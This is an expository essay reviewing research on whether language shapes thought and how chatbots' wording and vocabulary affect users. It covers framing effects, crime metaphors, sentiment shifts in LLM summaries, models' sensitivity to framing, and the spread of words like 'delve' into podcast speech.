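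The comparison with untrained people is less clear, because the group trained on "more" and "less" differed only marginally from untrained English speakers (p = 0.06). Practising "longer" and "shorter" may have caused part of the gap between the trained groups by making people pay less attention to fullness than usual. Casasanto and colleagues also warn that comparing almost 200 pairs of things could itself change how people estimate time.

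Another possible explanation is that the training made one group notice the water in the containers more, whether or not they had learned to think of time as an amount. Half the training sentences compared physical objects, such as a teaspoon and an ocean, so this group spent 20 minutes thinking about amounts. A third group that used "more" and "less" only for objects would have helped to separate these explanations.

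Even if the metaphor was responsible, the training probably did not create a new idea. Casasanto and colleagues note that monkeys associate longer lines with longer durations, and that human infants can learn to link duration with either length or size. They think each use of a metaphor strengthens one of these existing associations and weakens its competitor, which seems plausible.

Nobody knows how long the change lasted, because the researchers did not test the students again. The effect showed up in a task that took 30 to 40 minutes, so it was not just a reaction to the last sentence the students had read. But they could easily have returned to their usual estimates by the next morning, after a day of hearing and saying "a long time".

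Longer exposure may have longer-lasting effects. In a pilot study by the same team, Greek speakers living in Greece showed no reliable effect of length on their estimates, while Greek speakers living in the United States were affected about as much as Americans. Both Greek groups received English instructions, so the language of the instructions did not cause the difference. However, people who move abroad may differ from those who stay, and the researchers did not test anyone both before and after moving.

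*The Whorfian time warp* (Bylund and Athanasopoulos, 2017) found a similar difference between Swedish speakers, who talk about duration as length, and Spanish speakers, who talk about it as amount. When bilinguals did the task in each language, their errors changed with the language. This suggests a more momentary effect than the Greek pilot study does. The bilinguals might have had both habits and switched between them, much as the Stanford students seem to have shifted towards a weaker habit they already had.

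The evidence that these effects persist during verbal interference is narrower. Casasanto and colleagues repeated only the line task, with 20 English speakers who recited letters aloud. Line length still affected their estimates, but the experiment included no Greek speakers or containers, so it can't show that the difference between the languages also persists.

### Which comes first, the word or the interest?

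If people with a word for something think about it differently, their interest may have led to the word rather than the other way around. A 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Temuulen Khishigsuren and colleagues shows how closely vocabularies can follow a community's circumstances. The researchers used dictionaries of more than 600 languages to estimate which concepts take up unusual space in each language. According to Language Log's *Sapir-Whorf redux*, these included snow in Inuktitut, lava in Samoan and oatmeal in Scots.

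Marshallese, a Pacific language, has the word *jatbo* for the smell of damp clothing. Linguist Lynne Murphy points out that English speakers can say the same thing in four words. Single words are more efficient, so people tend to develop them for things they often discuss. If Marshallese speakers notice damp clothes sooner than English speakers do, the humid climate is a more likely reason than the word.

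The linguist Geoffrey Pullum wrote in 1989 that horse breeders naturally have names for breeds and ages, and that this tells us nothing interesting about language and thought. Lupyan and Zettersten reply that he explains why a word exists but not how it affects people who learn it later. Languages gained colour words partly because people began to make dyes and coloured goods, but a child who learns English today learns "purple" without first taking an interest in dyes.

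A community's interests may create a word, and the word may then help newcomers notice what the community cares about. We therefore can't tell how much the words themselves contribute from the size of a vocabulary or a difference between two communities. For geometry, Lupyan and Zettersten offer some evidence that shapes aren't easy to name just because they are easy to see. In preliminary results, Americans did better on shape problems whose answers were easy to name in English, but ease of naming in English did not predict which problems were easier for speakers of two Amazonian languages.

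A survey of chatbot users would have the same problem. Someone who learned the term "index fund" from a chatbot may have asked about savings because they were already interested in saving.

### Learning a term from a chatbot

Suppose someone dislikes a course but has already paid for it, and asks a chatbot whether to finish it. The chatbot replies that the fee is a "sunk cost" and shouldn't affect the decision, because the money is gone whether they stay or leave. If they drop the course, the explanation probably changed their mind, and it could have done so without the term. The term itself matters only if it helps them later, such as when they are sitting through a bad film or paying for another repair to an old car.

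The experiments give some reason to think that learning a term like "sunk cost" could change how someone thinks. The term marks a distinction many people don't routinely make, and it is short enough to come to mind quickly. A name may help people see what a film ticket and a car repair have in common, which is harder than seeing that two aliens have the same base. But the people who learned about aliens had 144 trials with immediate feedback, and the Stanford students chose the new words themselves 192 times. A chatbot user may read a term once, in one example, and never use it.

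A chatbot tutor would come closer to these conditions. It could describe new cases, ask the user which ones involve a sunk cost and correct mistakes. But it could also teach a category badly. A user who learns that "sunk cost" means "give up on things you have paid for" might abandon a course a week before the final exam, even though finishing would take little effort and bring a qualification.

None of the experiments described here used a chatbot. To test the effect of the term, researchers could have a chatbot give everyone the same explanation and practice, but give the name "sunk cost" to only a random half. A week later, both groups would advise people in new situations that mention neither the term nor the chatbot. Asking them to define "sunk cost" instead would show only whether they remembered the term. If the group that learned the name gave better advice, the name would have helped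 beyond the explanation and practice.

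## Does wording change judgement, and does it when a model chooses the words?

A chatbot can affect what people decide using only words they already know, for example by describing an operation by how many patients survive or by how many die. Psychologists have been measuring the effects of such differences in wording for more than 40 years. When people choose between a safe option and a gamble, the wording reliably changes what many of them pick. The evidence on metaphors is contradictory. Language models often change the tone of a text when they summarise it, but there is still little evidence on how this affects readers.

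### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

Equivalence framing uses logically interchangeable descriptions, such as calling minced beef 80% lean or 20% fat. Emphasis framing stresses different sides of the same issue, as when one politician presents help for the poor as a humanitarian act and another presents it as government spending. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a count of 380 papers on framing from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% studied emphasis and only about 20% equivalence. A change of emphasis gives people different things to consider, so responding to it isn't necessarily a mistake. Equivalence framing is the cleaner test of wording because the facts stay the same.

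The best-known example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, reprint it in full. Participants imagine that an unusual disease is expected to kill 600 people, and they choose between two programmes. One group reads that Program A will save 200 people, while Program B offers a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under Program C, while Program D offers a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

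A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, since a third of 600 is 200. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure programme, compared with 22% of the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before. "Saved" invites people to start from 600 deaths and count upwards, while "die" invites them to start from none. In a later version of the theory, the value of a gain is its size raised to the power 0.88. If we leave out the theory's separate adjustment for probabilities, the two gains compare like this:

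sure programme: 200^0.88 ≈ 106

gamble: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

The sure programme is worth more. The same curve applied to the deaths gives:

sure programme: 400^0.88 ≈ 195

gamble: 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 186

Here the smaller number is better, so the theory predicts that people will choose the gamble. The theory also multiplies losses by about 2.25, because people mind losing more than they enjoy gaining, but this affects both options equally, so it doesn't change the prediction.

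### How well the result holds up

The table shows how many people chose the sure programme in later experiments. The pooled figures come from a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that Kühberger describes. The last two rows come from *Online panels in social science research*, which compared people recruited through different websites.

| Participants | Sure programme, "saved" | Sure programme, "die" | Gap in percentage points |
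|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Pooled experiments, 1999 | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 74% | 41% | 33 |
| Prime Panels members | 64% | 37% | 27 |

The effect is smaller than in the original experiment, but it keeps appearing. Rachev and colleagues put the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries in the spring of 2020, when many of them were living through a real outbreak. Responses to the two wordings differed by 0.69 standard deviations. The difference was 0.60 in the Many Labs project, which repeated the experiment with 36 groups of people. That project counted every result, significant or not, so selective publication can't have inflated the figure. Kühberger also settles on about 0.60, which is roughly equivalent to 36% of people choosing an option under one wording and 64% under the other.

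Other kinds of equivalence framing have weaker support. Health campaigns often stress either the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting, and meta-analyses have found that the two differ in persuasiveness by about 0.10 standard deviations or less. For food, one meta-analysis of 25 studies found that positive wording had a strong effect on people's attitudes (0.82) but almost none on their intentions (0.05). A shopper may well think better of beef labelled "80% lean" but still buy the same amount.

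### What people read into a frame

Prospect theory may not be the whole explanation. The sentence "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers both possible outcomes. In 2001 the political scientist James Druckman changed the description of the sure programme to "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger and his colleagues also removed the effect by deleting half of the gamble's description. Both results suggest that people respond to whichever outcomes the text mentions.

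Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie proposed that the wording also carries information. People tend to call a cup half full when they had expected it to be emptier. Someone who says that a programme will save 200 people may be hinting that this is a good result. A reader who takes the hint is being sensible, even though the arithmetic is the same in both versions. The two descriptions would be equivalent only if the writer had picked between them at random and the reader knew it.

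Hints can't explain everything, though, because starlings show a similar effect. Barnaby Marsh and Alex Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between a key that always gave four pellets and a key that gave two or six with equal chance. Four pellets is a gain for a bird expecting one and a loss for a bird expecting seven, and the birds' choices shifted much as people's do. Researchers have reported comparable effects in rats, capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and bonobos, so words are evidently just one way of setting a reference point.

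### Crime as a beast or a virus

Metaphors can frame an issue more subtly. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that common metaphors, such as cancer as an enemy in a war, guide how people think and act (*Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* summarises their theory). In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested a similar idea with a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. In the first experiment, half of the 485 students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical crime figures. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest favoured social reforms, such as better schools.

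In the second experiment, the two reports differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large (71% versus 54%). Very few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the crime statistics instead.

Two further experiments gave null results that help narrow down the cause. In one, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. The two groups' proposals didn't differ, so just having the idea in mind was not enough to change them. In the other, the metaphor came at the end of the report and didn't affect which aspect of the problem people wanted to investigate. When it came at the beginning, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group wanted to look into the police or prisons. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next.

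They also reported, in the most quoted part of the paper, that the metaphor made more difference than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. But with 82 Democrats and 57 Republicans, the one-word experiment could measure the gap between the parties only to within about 17 percentage points either way, which is as large as the metaphor's effect. The report that participants read also described an invented city and mentioned no politicians. Party loyalty may matter little to an open question like this, and much more when people know which party supports which policy, so the comparison doesn't mean that one word could outweigh someone's politics in an election.

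In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the same two researchers gave people a list of measures to choose from. They found an effect even among participants who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, did not find this effect. The original crime report contained many other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", that fit both a beast and a virus. They pointed out that these might have reinforced the first metaphor, so they wrote a second version without them. They also added a neutral opening, "Crime is a problem", which the original experiments had lacked.

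In four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, neither the opening metaphor nor the supporting ones reliably affected which measures people preferred. Simply reading about crime did have an effect. In the two experiments that asked for people's views beforehand, people moved towards enforcement afterwards, whichever version they had read.

The fourth experiment, with 1,026 people, is the most informative, because Steen and colleagues had calculated that about 970 would give them a good chance of detecting even a small effect. By their counts, 53% of the beast group and 55% of the virus group ranked an enforcement measure first. The margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so they would almost certainly have detected a 17-point gap in the original direction.

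Defenders of the original result can point to differences between the tasks. In three of the five experiments from 2011, people wrote down their own ideas, and a metaphor may do more to bring an idea to mind than to change how people rank a ready-made list. One of the five measures on the later list, neighbourhood watch schemes combined with community outreach, counted as enforcement although it fits the virus metaphor just as well. But the 2013 follow-up also used a list and did find an effect, so the format can't fully explain the difference in results. Most likely, a single metaphor has a much smaller effect than the first experiments suggested, or it works only under conditions that these experiments did not identify.

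### Is framing a Whorfian effect?

Writers who apply Whorf to chatbots often rely on framing research without saying so, and there is a case for using that evidence. Framing experiments keep the facts the same, change the words and find that people decide differently, which is close to what Whorf's critics have always asked for. Whorf's own first examples also involved word choice within a single language, such as "empty gasoline drums" in English. Khalidi's doubts about drawing a firm line between a language and a vocabulary apply here too. Brief practice with an unfamiliar metaphor for time also shifted English speakers' estimates of duration, so the same process might produce both framing effects and differences between languages. For example, if speakers of some language always had to describe risks in terms of deaths, a framing effect could become a Whorfian one.

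I think the case against counting this effect as linguistic relativity is stronger. Linguistic relativity is about differences between languages, but both groups in the disease problem speak the same language. They know the words "saved" and "die", and would agree on reflection that saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400. Adding the missing half of the sentence removes the effect, so it seems to depend on what a message leaves out and not on the categories English uses. If Sher and McKenzie are right, part of the effect is ordinary communication, which Bloom and Keil would exclude. The starling evidence also supports the case against, because starlings have no language.

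Metaphors match Whorf's idea more closely, since they are supposed to organise how people think about a subject, but the evidence for their effect is the weakest.

Framing experiments are better evidence than any comparison of languages that a model's wording can change what its users decide. They don't show that a model changes how users think in general, because the disease problem records only one choice, made moments after reading one description.

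Sher and McKenzie's account also raises a problem specific to AI. When a doctor says that 90% of patients survive an operation, a patient may reasonably infer that the doctor considers this a good rate. A model may have produced the same phrase because it is common in medical writing, without anything like the doctor's opinion of this operation. A reader who makes the same inference could then be misled, even though the sentence is accurate.

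### How often models change the frame

People now read many texts only as a model's summary, and a summary can have a different tone from its source. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened when four models summarised 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases on average.

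| Model | Reviews with a changed label | News interviews with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

Without Phi-3-mini, the average falls to 19%. Complete reversals were rare. No model turned more than 2.2% of texts from negative to positive, or more than 1.8% from positive to negative. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral. In the news interviews, 7% to 9% of summaries turned a neutral text negative, and 9% to 13% turned a negative text neutral.

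These figures are rough at best. A mistake by the labelling model counts as a change of frame, and a text near the border between neutral and positive can easily change label without sounding very different. The models are also small or outdated by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may do better. These are also not pure cases of equivalence framing, because a summary may sound more neutral when it leaves out the customer's complaint or praise, and the reader then loses information as well as tone.

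Alessa and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman and assume that such changes affect readers, but they did not test any readers. The disease problem is weak evidence for that assumption because it involves a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, which most product reviews don't offer. The research on attitudes to food is more comparable, and it suggests that a duller summary might lower a shopper's opinion of the headphones but have little effect on whether they buy them.

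### Reworded claims in front of readers

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) comes closer to what is needed, because a model reworded claims and people then judged the results. The researchers took short factual claims that human annotators had already checked and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each one in five styles, which appealed to authority, consensus, emotion, sensation or prestige. They told the model to leave the basic claim unchanged. For example, "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" became "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas." A second model checked that each version still made the same claim.

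The human test used 40 claims, half of them true, in all six versions. Each of 120 people judged 20 statements without looking anything up. The share of false claims that people accepted varied with the wording (p = 0.038), but the share of true claims they accepted did not vary reliably (p = 0.23).

The data don't show that a model's wording makes people believe falsehoods but leaves true beliefs unchanged. The result was significant for false claims and not for true ones, but this doesn't show that the two results differ from each other, and the researchers report no direct comparison. The association for false claims was also weak, at about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, calculated from the published figures. The analysis also treats all the judgements as independent, although each person contributed 20.

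De Lima and colleagues also report that framing effects appeared only when people said they knew the topic well. They tested this by comparing the acceptance rate for each version with chance (50%). These people accepted the emotional and prestige versions of false claims significantly more than half the time, but they did the same with the original wording, at 66%. This is better evidence of overconfidence than of framing, because people who felt familiar with a topic were both surer of their answers and worse at rejecting false claims.

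It is also hard to change the wording without adding evidence. Adding "according to a widely recognized authority" to a statement of where Vaughan was born tells readers that an expert has confirmed it, and a sensible reader should give that some weight. A stricter experiment would use pairs such as "saved" and "die", where neither version adds evidence. It would present both versions as answers from the same chatbot and tell some readers that a coin toss had decided the wording. If the effect shrank for those readers, part of it must have come from what people assume about the chatbot's reasons for choosing its words.

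### When people read further

Someone who consults a chatbot usually reads more than one sentence, so it matters whether a frame's influence survives further reading. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment with 391 people in Britain, although the experiment's main purpose was to see whether models could imitate them. Participants rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a statement in favour, such as that shootouts are a good way to decide football matches. The other half saw a statement that they are a bad way. Participants then read three Reddit comments and rated their agreement again.

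The wording affected people's first answers on shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Those who saw the favourable statement expressed more support, perhaps simply because people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey shows them. The wording had no reliable effect on how far they changed their minds after reading the comments. On basic income, for example, average support fell by 0.43 points on a five-point scale with one wording and by 0.36 with the other. The frame evidently didn't distort how people took in the arguments, although Thibodeau and Boroditsky's account of metaphor might have led us to expect that it would. But Pohl and colleagues' result doesn't mean that reading cancelled the frame's effect, because two groups that start apart and move by the same amount stay apart.

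In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave 198 students four choices similar to the disease problem, two worded as gains and two as losses. Before each choice, students could open up to four cards with details such as costs and side effects. When they opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain problems and 49% in the loss problems. When they opened all four, the figures were 67% and 61%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

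More information may have weakened the framing effect, but the design can't show that it did. Everyone saw the gain problems, about an outbreak and a reserve fund, before the loss problems, about a storm and a wildfire, so topic and order could account for some of the gap. Students also chose how many cards to open, and opened fewer as the survey went on. Those who read all four may already have been more careful.

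Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the problems to six models, with the wording properly balanced across topics, and the models were highly sensitive to the wording. Without cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time when the problem mentioned gains, but only 38% of the time when it mentioned losses. Across the six models, the gap between the two wordings ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. The researchers tested only models that answer directly, and they cite other work from 2026 in which models that reason before answering were largely unaffected.

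With the more sensitive models, the user's own wording can also affect the decision. Someone who asks what to do about the 400 jobs a company will lose may get bolder advice than someone who asks about the 200 it can keep. The user might then decide differently because of that advice, even if the model's phrasing had no effect.

The cards may have helped partly because one described what each option would save and another what it would lose, so a student who opened both had read the problem in both frames. That would fit Druckman's finding that the effect disappears when the description is complete. A chatbot could easily do the same by writing that a programme would save 200 of the 600 people and that the other 400 would die. Emphasis framing is harder to correct, because a summary always leaves something out.

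## Do people adopt the words that chatbots favour?

A model's wording can affect a decision even if the reader never repeats it. Many writers who worry about chatbots' effect on thought also assume that users adopt the chatbots' words, and some users evidently do. In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" about 44% more than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, before its use declined. In an experiment, people who had chatted with a bot that said "mug" rather than "cup" tended to keep saying "mug" a few minutes later. Both findings are about vocabulary, and the researchers did not test whether anyone had begun to think differently.

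### Which words ChatGPT favours

Yakura and colleagues, in a much enlarged version of their study from July 2026, began by measuring ChatGPT's preferences. They took texts that people had written before its release, asked OpenAI's models to polish, improve or clarify them, and compared how many documents contained each word before and after. The main measure uses research abstracts and three models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo). If p is the share of documents that contain a word, the odds of the word are p / (1 − p), and its GPT score is:

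GPT score = ln(odds in the edited texts) − ln(odds in the originals)

If "delve" appeared in 1 of every 1,000 original abstracts and 100 of every 1,000 edited ones, its odds would rise from about 0.001 to 0.111, a factor of about 111. Its score would be the natural log of that factor, about 4.7. A word scores zero if editing doesn't change how common it is. Because nobody knows which models and instructions people used, the researchers repeated the calculation for 1,000 random mixtures of them and took the median.

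"Delve" had the highest score, above 4, which means that editing multiplied its odds by more than fifty. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5. These habits probably come from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study of a Llama model that supports this. The habits can fade in newer models. On one set of abstracts, GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380 and GPT-4o by about 40, while GPT-5 used the word less than the human authors had.

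### Why written text is weak evidence

These words have become more common on the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, analysed 490,000 English-language pages. It counted words that models tend to overuse, from "delve" and "tapestry" to ordinary words like "key" and "significant". On pages published since ChatGPT's release, the rate rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in 2026. It had already reached 21 by the second half of 2023.

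Machine-written pages may account for the whole increase in these words. An AI detector found signs of machine authorship on 10% of all the pages collected in July 2026, and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. If human writers still used these words 12 times in every 10,000, and the machine-written 35% used them 52 times, the average would be 26 without any person having adopted them.

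The 35% figure is uncertain because Pew Research Center found publication dates on only about 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages are not a random sample of the web. Removing the pages that the detector flags wouldn't solve the problem either. The detector relies partly on word choice, so it may flag pages written by people who have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary.

Academic writing has the same ambiguity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had passed through a language model. The estimate is based on an excess of certain words, taken as a sign of machine editing, but some of the researchers may have typed "delve" themselves. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) notes that detecting a shift in texts doesn't show whether human language has changed.

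Unscripted speech is better evidence because nobody can paste a word into a live conversation. The speaker has to think of it.

### "Delve" with and without ChatGPT

Yakura and colleagues collected English-language podcasts from January 2017 to April 2026. They kept episodes in which at least two people took turns to speak, then used a classifier to remove those that sounded scripted. The classifier was trained on 399 episodes that three people had rated for hesitations, repetitions and corrections, and it was right about 90% of the time. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk. The researchers transcribed all the episodes with the same software, because YouTube's transcripts suddenly contained many more "um"s from about May 2020, probably after a change of transcription model.

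The use of "delve" might have risen after November 2022 anyway, so the researchers built a synthetic control, an estimate of how often people would have said the word if ChatGPT had never appeared. They measured the share of episodes containing "delve" each month, then looked for other words whose use had followed a similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They left out the 20 words closest in meaning, which people might use less as they used "delve" more, and any words that ChatGPT noticeably favoured or avoided. From the 100 best remaining matches, they calculated the weighted average that tracked "delve" most closely.

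The resulting mixture is 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma", 11% "Mars" and smaller shares of a few other words. These words don't need to be related to "delve" in meaning. If the mixture moved with "delve" for six years, its later path is a reasonable guess at what "delve" would have done. To check whether such a gap could arise by chance, the researchers built a control for each of the 100 other words. None departed from its control as sharply as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.010, the lowest the test can produce.

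The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its control, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |
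| Broad mix of categories | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The rise in "delve" is clear in science and technology, likely in business and education, and undetectable in sports and in the broad mix. The best evidence therefore comes from speakers who probably read and discuss AI far more than most people. By early 2026 every estimate was below the control, but only the interval for the broad mix excludes zero. In science and technology, the safer conclusion is that use of "delve" returned to roughly its old level, rather than falling below it.

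### The other words

"Delve" could have been a fluke, so the researchers repeated the analysis for 3,535 word stems. Of the 36 with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose relative to their controls after the release, 13 of them by enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The other eight fell, two of them clearly. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. The average rise disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis with each of 28 earlier dates in place of the real release date.

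The typical change was modest. On average, the growth rate of the 36 words increased by about 7 percentage points a year, which adds up to around 11% over 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report that the median word peaked at about 50% above its control, but this figure measures each word only at its highest point.

A synthetic control can't rule out the effects of other things that changed at the same time. After ChatGPT appeared, technology podcasts had many more AI products to discuss, and talk about products naturally involves words like "innovative" and "groundbreaking", both among the 36. Yakura and colleagues answer that the words they identified have no obvious connection with language models, which is convincing for "meticulous" but less so for "innovative".

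A smaller, separate study supports the general pattern, though not all the details. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022. Of 20 words that models overuse, 14 became more common and six less common, a significant increase overall. Of 87 synonyms for these words, 42 rose and 45 fell. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from about 32 uses to 47, which could easily be chance. "Crucial" fell by 25%, although it rose relative to its control in the larger study. "Align" rose by 37%, perhaps because guests were talking about aligning AI with human values.

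Anderson and colleagues do not settle the cause. Many of these words were already becoming more popular in writing before ChatGPT, so models may have amplified a trend that people had started. The synthetic control addresses this objection better than a simple before-and-after count, because it is built to match each word's earlier trend.

### Why "delve" fell

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024. By then the press and social media had made it a well-known sign of AI writing, and speakers may have begun to avoid it. Newer models also used it less, so people would have come across it less often. Avoidance and reduced exposure probably both contributed, but reduced exposure is unlikely to explain all of the decline, because GPT-4o, which became free to use in May 2024, still favoured "delve" heavily when it edited abstracts.

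Writers seem to have turned against "delve" too. Anderson and colleagues found that its use in biomedical abstracts dropped from about 22 times per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. Other research cited in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* suggests that the most conspicuous AI words decline after public scrutiny while less notorious ones keep rising. Similarly, in the podcasts, use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated after use of "delve" fell.

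Many people apparently stopped saying "delve" once they heard that it made them sound like a chatbot. The grammatical patterns that interested Whorf are much harder to drop, and no English speaker could stop using the past tense in the same way.

### Mugs and cups

The podcasts don't show where any particular speaker picked up a word. Someone who says "delve" on air may have got it from ChatGPT, from a colleague or from an article that a model had edited. To test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to make people adopt its words, Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people recruited online in April 2026.

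Participants played a guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, they saw six cartoons and asked the chatbot questions to work out which one it had been given. They then described that cartoon aloud. The chatbot had hidden instructions to use one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix", and never to switch to the other word if the participant used it. Each word came up in four rounds.

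During the game, people used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. When they described new pictures afterwards, with no chatbot present, they still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Finally, the researchers asked them to choose between the two words, and they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time.

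Only 15 people (3%) said they had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. The question was about the chatbot's language, so the answers don't show whether people had noticed a change in their own.

Because the chatbot's words were random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. How long the effect lasts is much less certain, as the whole experiment took place in one session. The conditions also favoured adoption, because the chatbot never varied its wording, people had to pay attention to that wording to win, and they practised the words aloud in every round. Someone who skims an answer containing "delve" doesn't pay close attention to the word or practise saying it.

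### People do this to each other

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people tend to reuse the words of whoever they are talking to, which they call lexical alignment or entrainment. *Lexical alignment is affected by addressee but not speaker nativeness* (Suffill, Kutasi and colleagues, 2021) describes two explanations. One is that people do this automatically, because a word they have just heard is easier to retrieve. This effect should wear off, and in one picture-matching task people were less likely to reuse their partner's word after eight intervening turns than after two. The other is that people deliberately choose words they expect their partner to understand.

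In 2011, Holly Branigan and colleagues found evidence for deliberate copying. Their participants matched and named pictures with an unseen partner, who sometimes used an odd name, such as "seat" for a chair. The partner was always a simple computer program, but people copied the odd names more often when they believed it was a computer than when they believed it was a person, and most often when they thought it was a basic computer.

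*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives this stronger alignment with computers as part of the reason speakers pick up a model's words, but the alignment doesn't explain the podcasts very well. People who say "seat" to help a limited machine have no reason to say "delve" to a human guest, who would understand "explore". An automatic effect, strengthened by repeated exposure, fits the podcasts better.

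Deliberate alignment may explain part of the result with mugs and cups. The final descriptions were meant to help a future player of the same game, so participants may have kept to words that had already worked. When they chose directly between the two words, with no listener involved, they still preferred the chatbot's word, but less strongly.

Yakura and colleagues say that the effect was about as large as in studies of human conversation. The comparison is rough because their study had no group with a human partner, but it gives no reason to think that people adopt a chatbot's words more readily than another person's. Unlike a human partner, though, one model talks with millions of people. In a simulation with 2,000 speakers, the researchers added a single source that never changed its preferred word and connected it to up to 10% of them. The word also spread to speakers who had no contact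 with the source, because they copied their neighbours.

### From words to thought

Yakura and colleagues conclude that people "internalize" a model's choice of words. Their evidence shows that the words come to mind more readily, which is a real change in the speaker's vocabulary. They deliberately picked pairs in which both words were familiar, similar in formality and suitable for the same cartoon. This makes the experiment a clean test of word choice, but it also makes an effect on thought unlikely, because words affect thought most when they mark a distinction that the alternative leaves out. The experiment did not measure perception, memory or reasoning, and Yakura and colleagues leave open which "more consequential associations and thinking patterns" might spread in the same way.

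Anderson and colleagues call the gradual uptake of a model's words a "seep-in" effect and worry that political or social beliefs could seep in too. But a synonym is unusually easy to adopt. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" takes little effort and contradicts nothing the person already believes, whereas a new opinion about taxes has to compete with old reasons and loyalties. The fact that people readily pick up a model's words is therefore weak evidence that they would pick up its beliefs.

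The best argument for a link between alignment and thought comes from a 1987 experiment by Simon Garrod and Anthony Anderson, which Suffill and colleagues describe. Pairs of people told each other where they were in a maze. If one said "I'm in B3", the other tended to give coordinates too, but if one said "I'm four up and one along", the other tended to describe a path. Partners also came to agree on what the descriptions meant, for example that A1 was the top left corner. They seem to have shared a way of picturing the maze as well as the words for it. A chatbot that always used coordinates might also pass on a way of picturing the maze.

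Even so, partners can use the same words without sharing an understanding. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) compared 32 pairs of people with 39 people who had an AI partner. The researchers measured how many words each description shared with the one before. They also checked whether descriptions became shorter, because repeating words does not by itself make communication more efficient.

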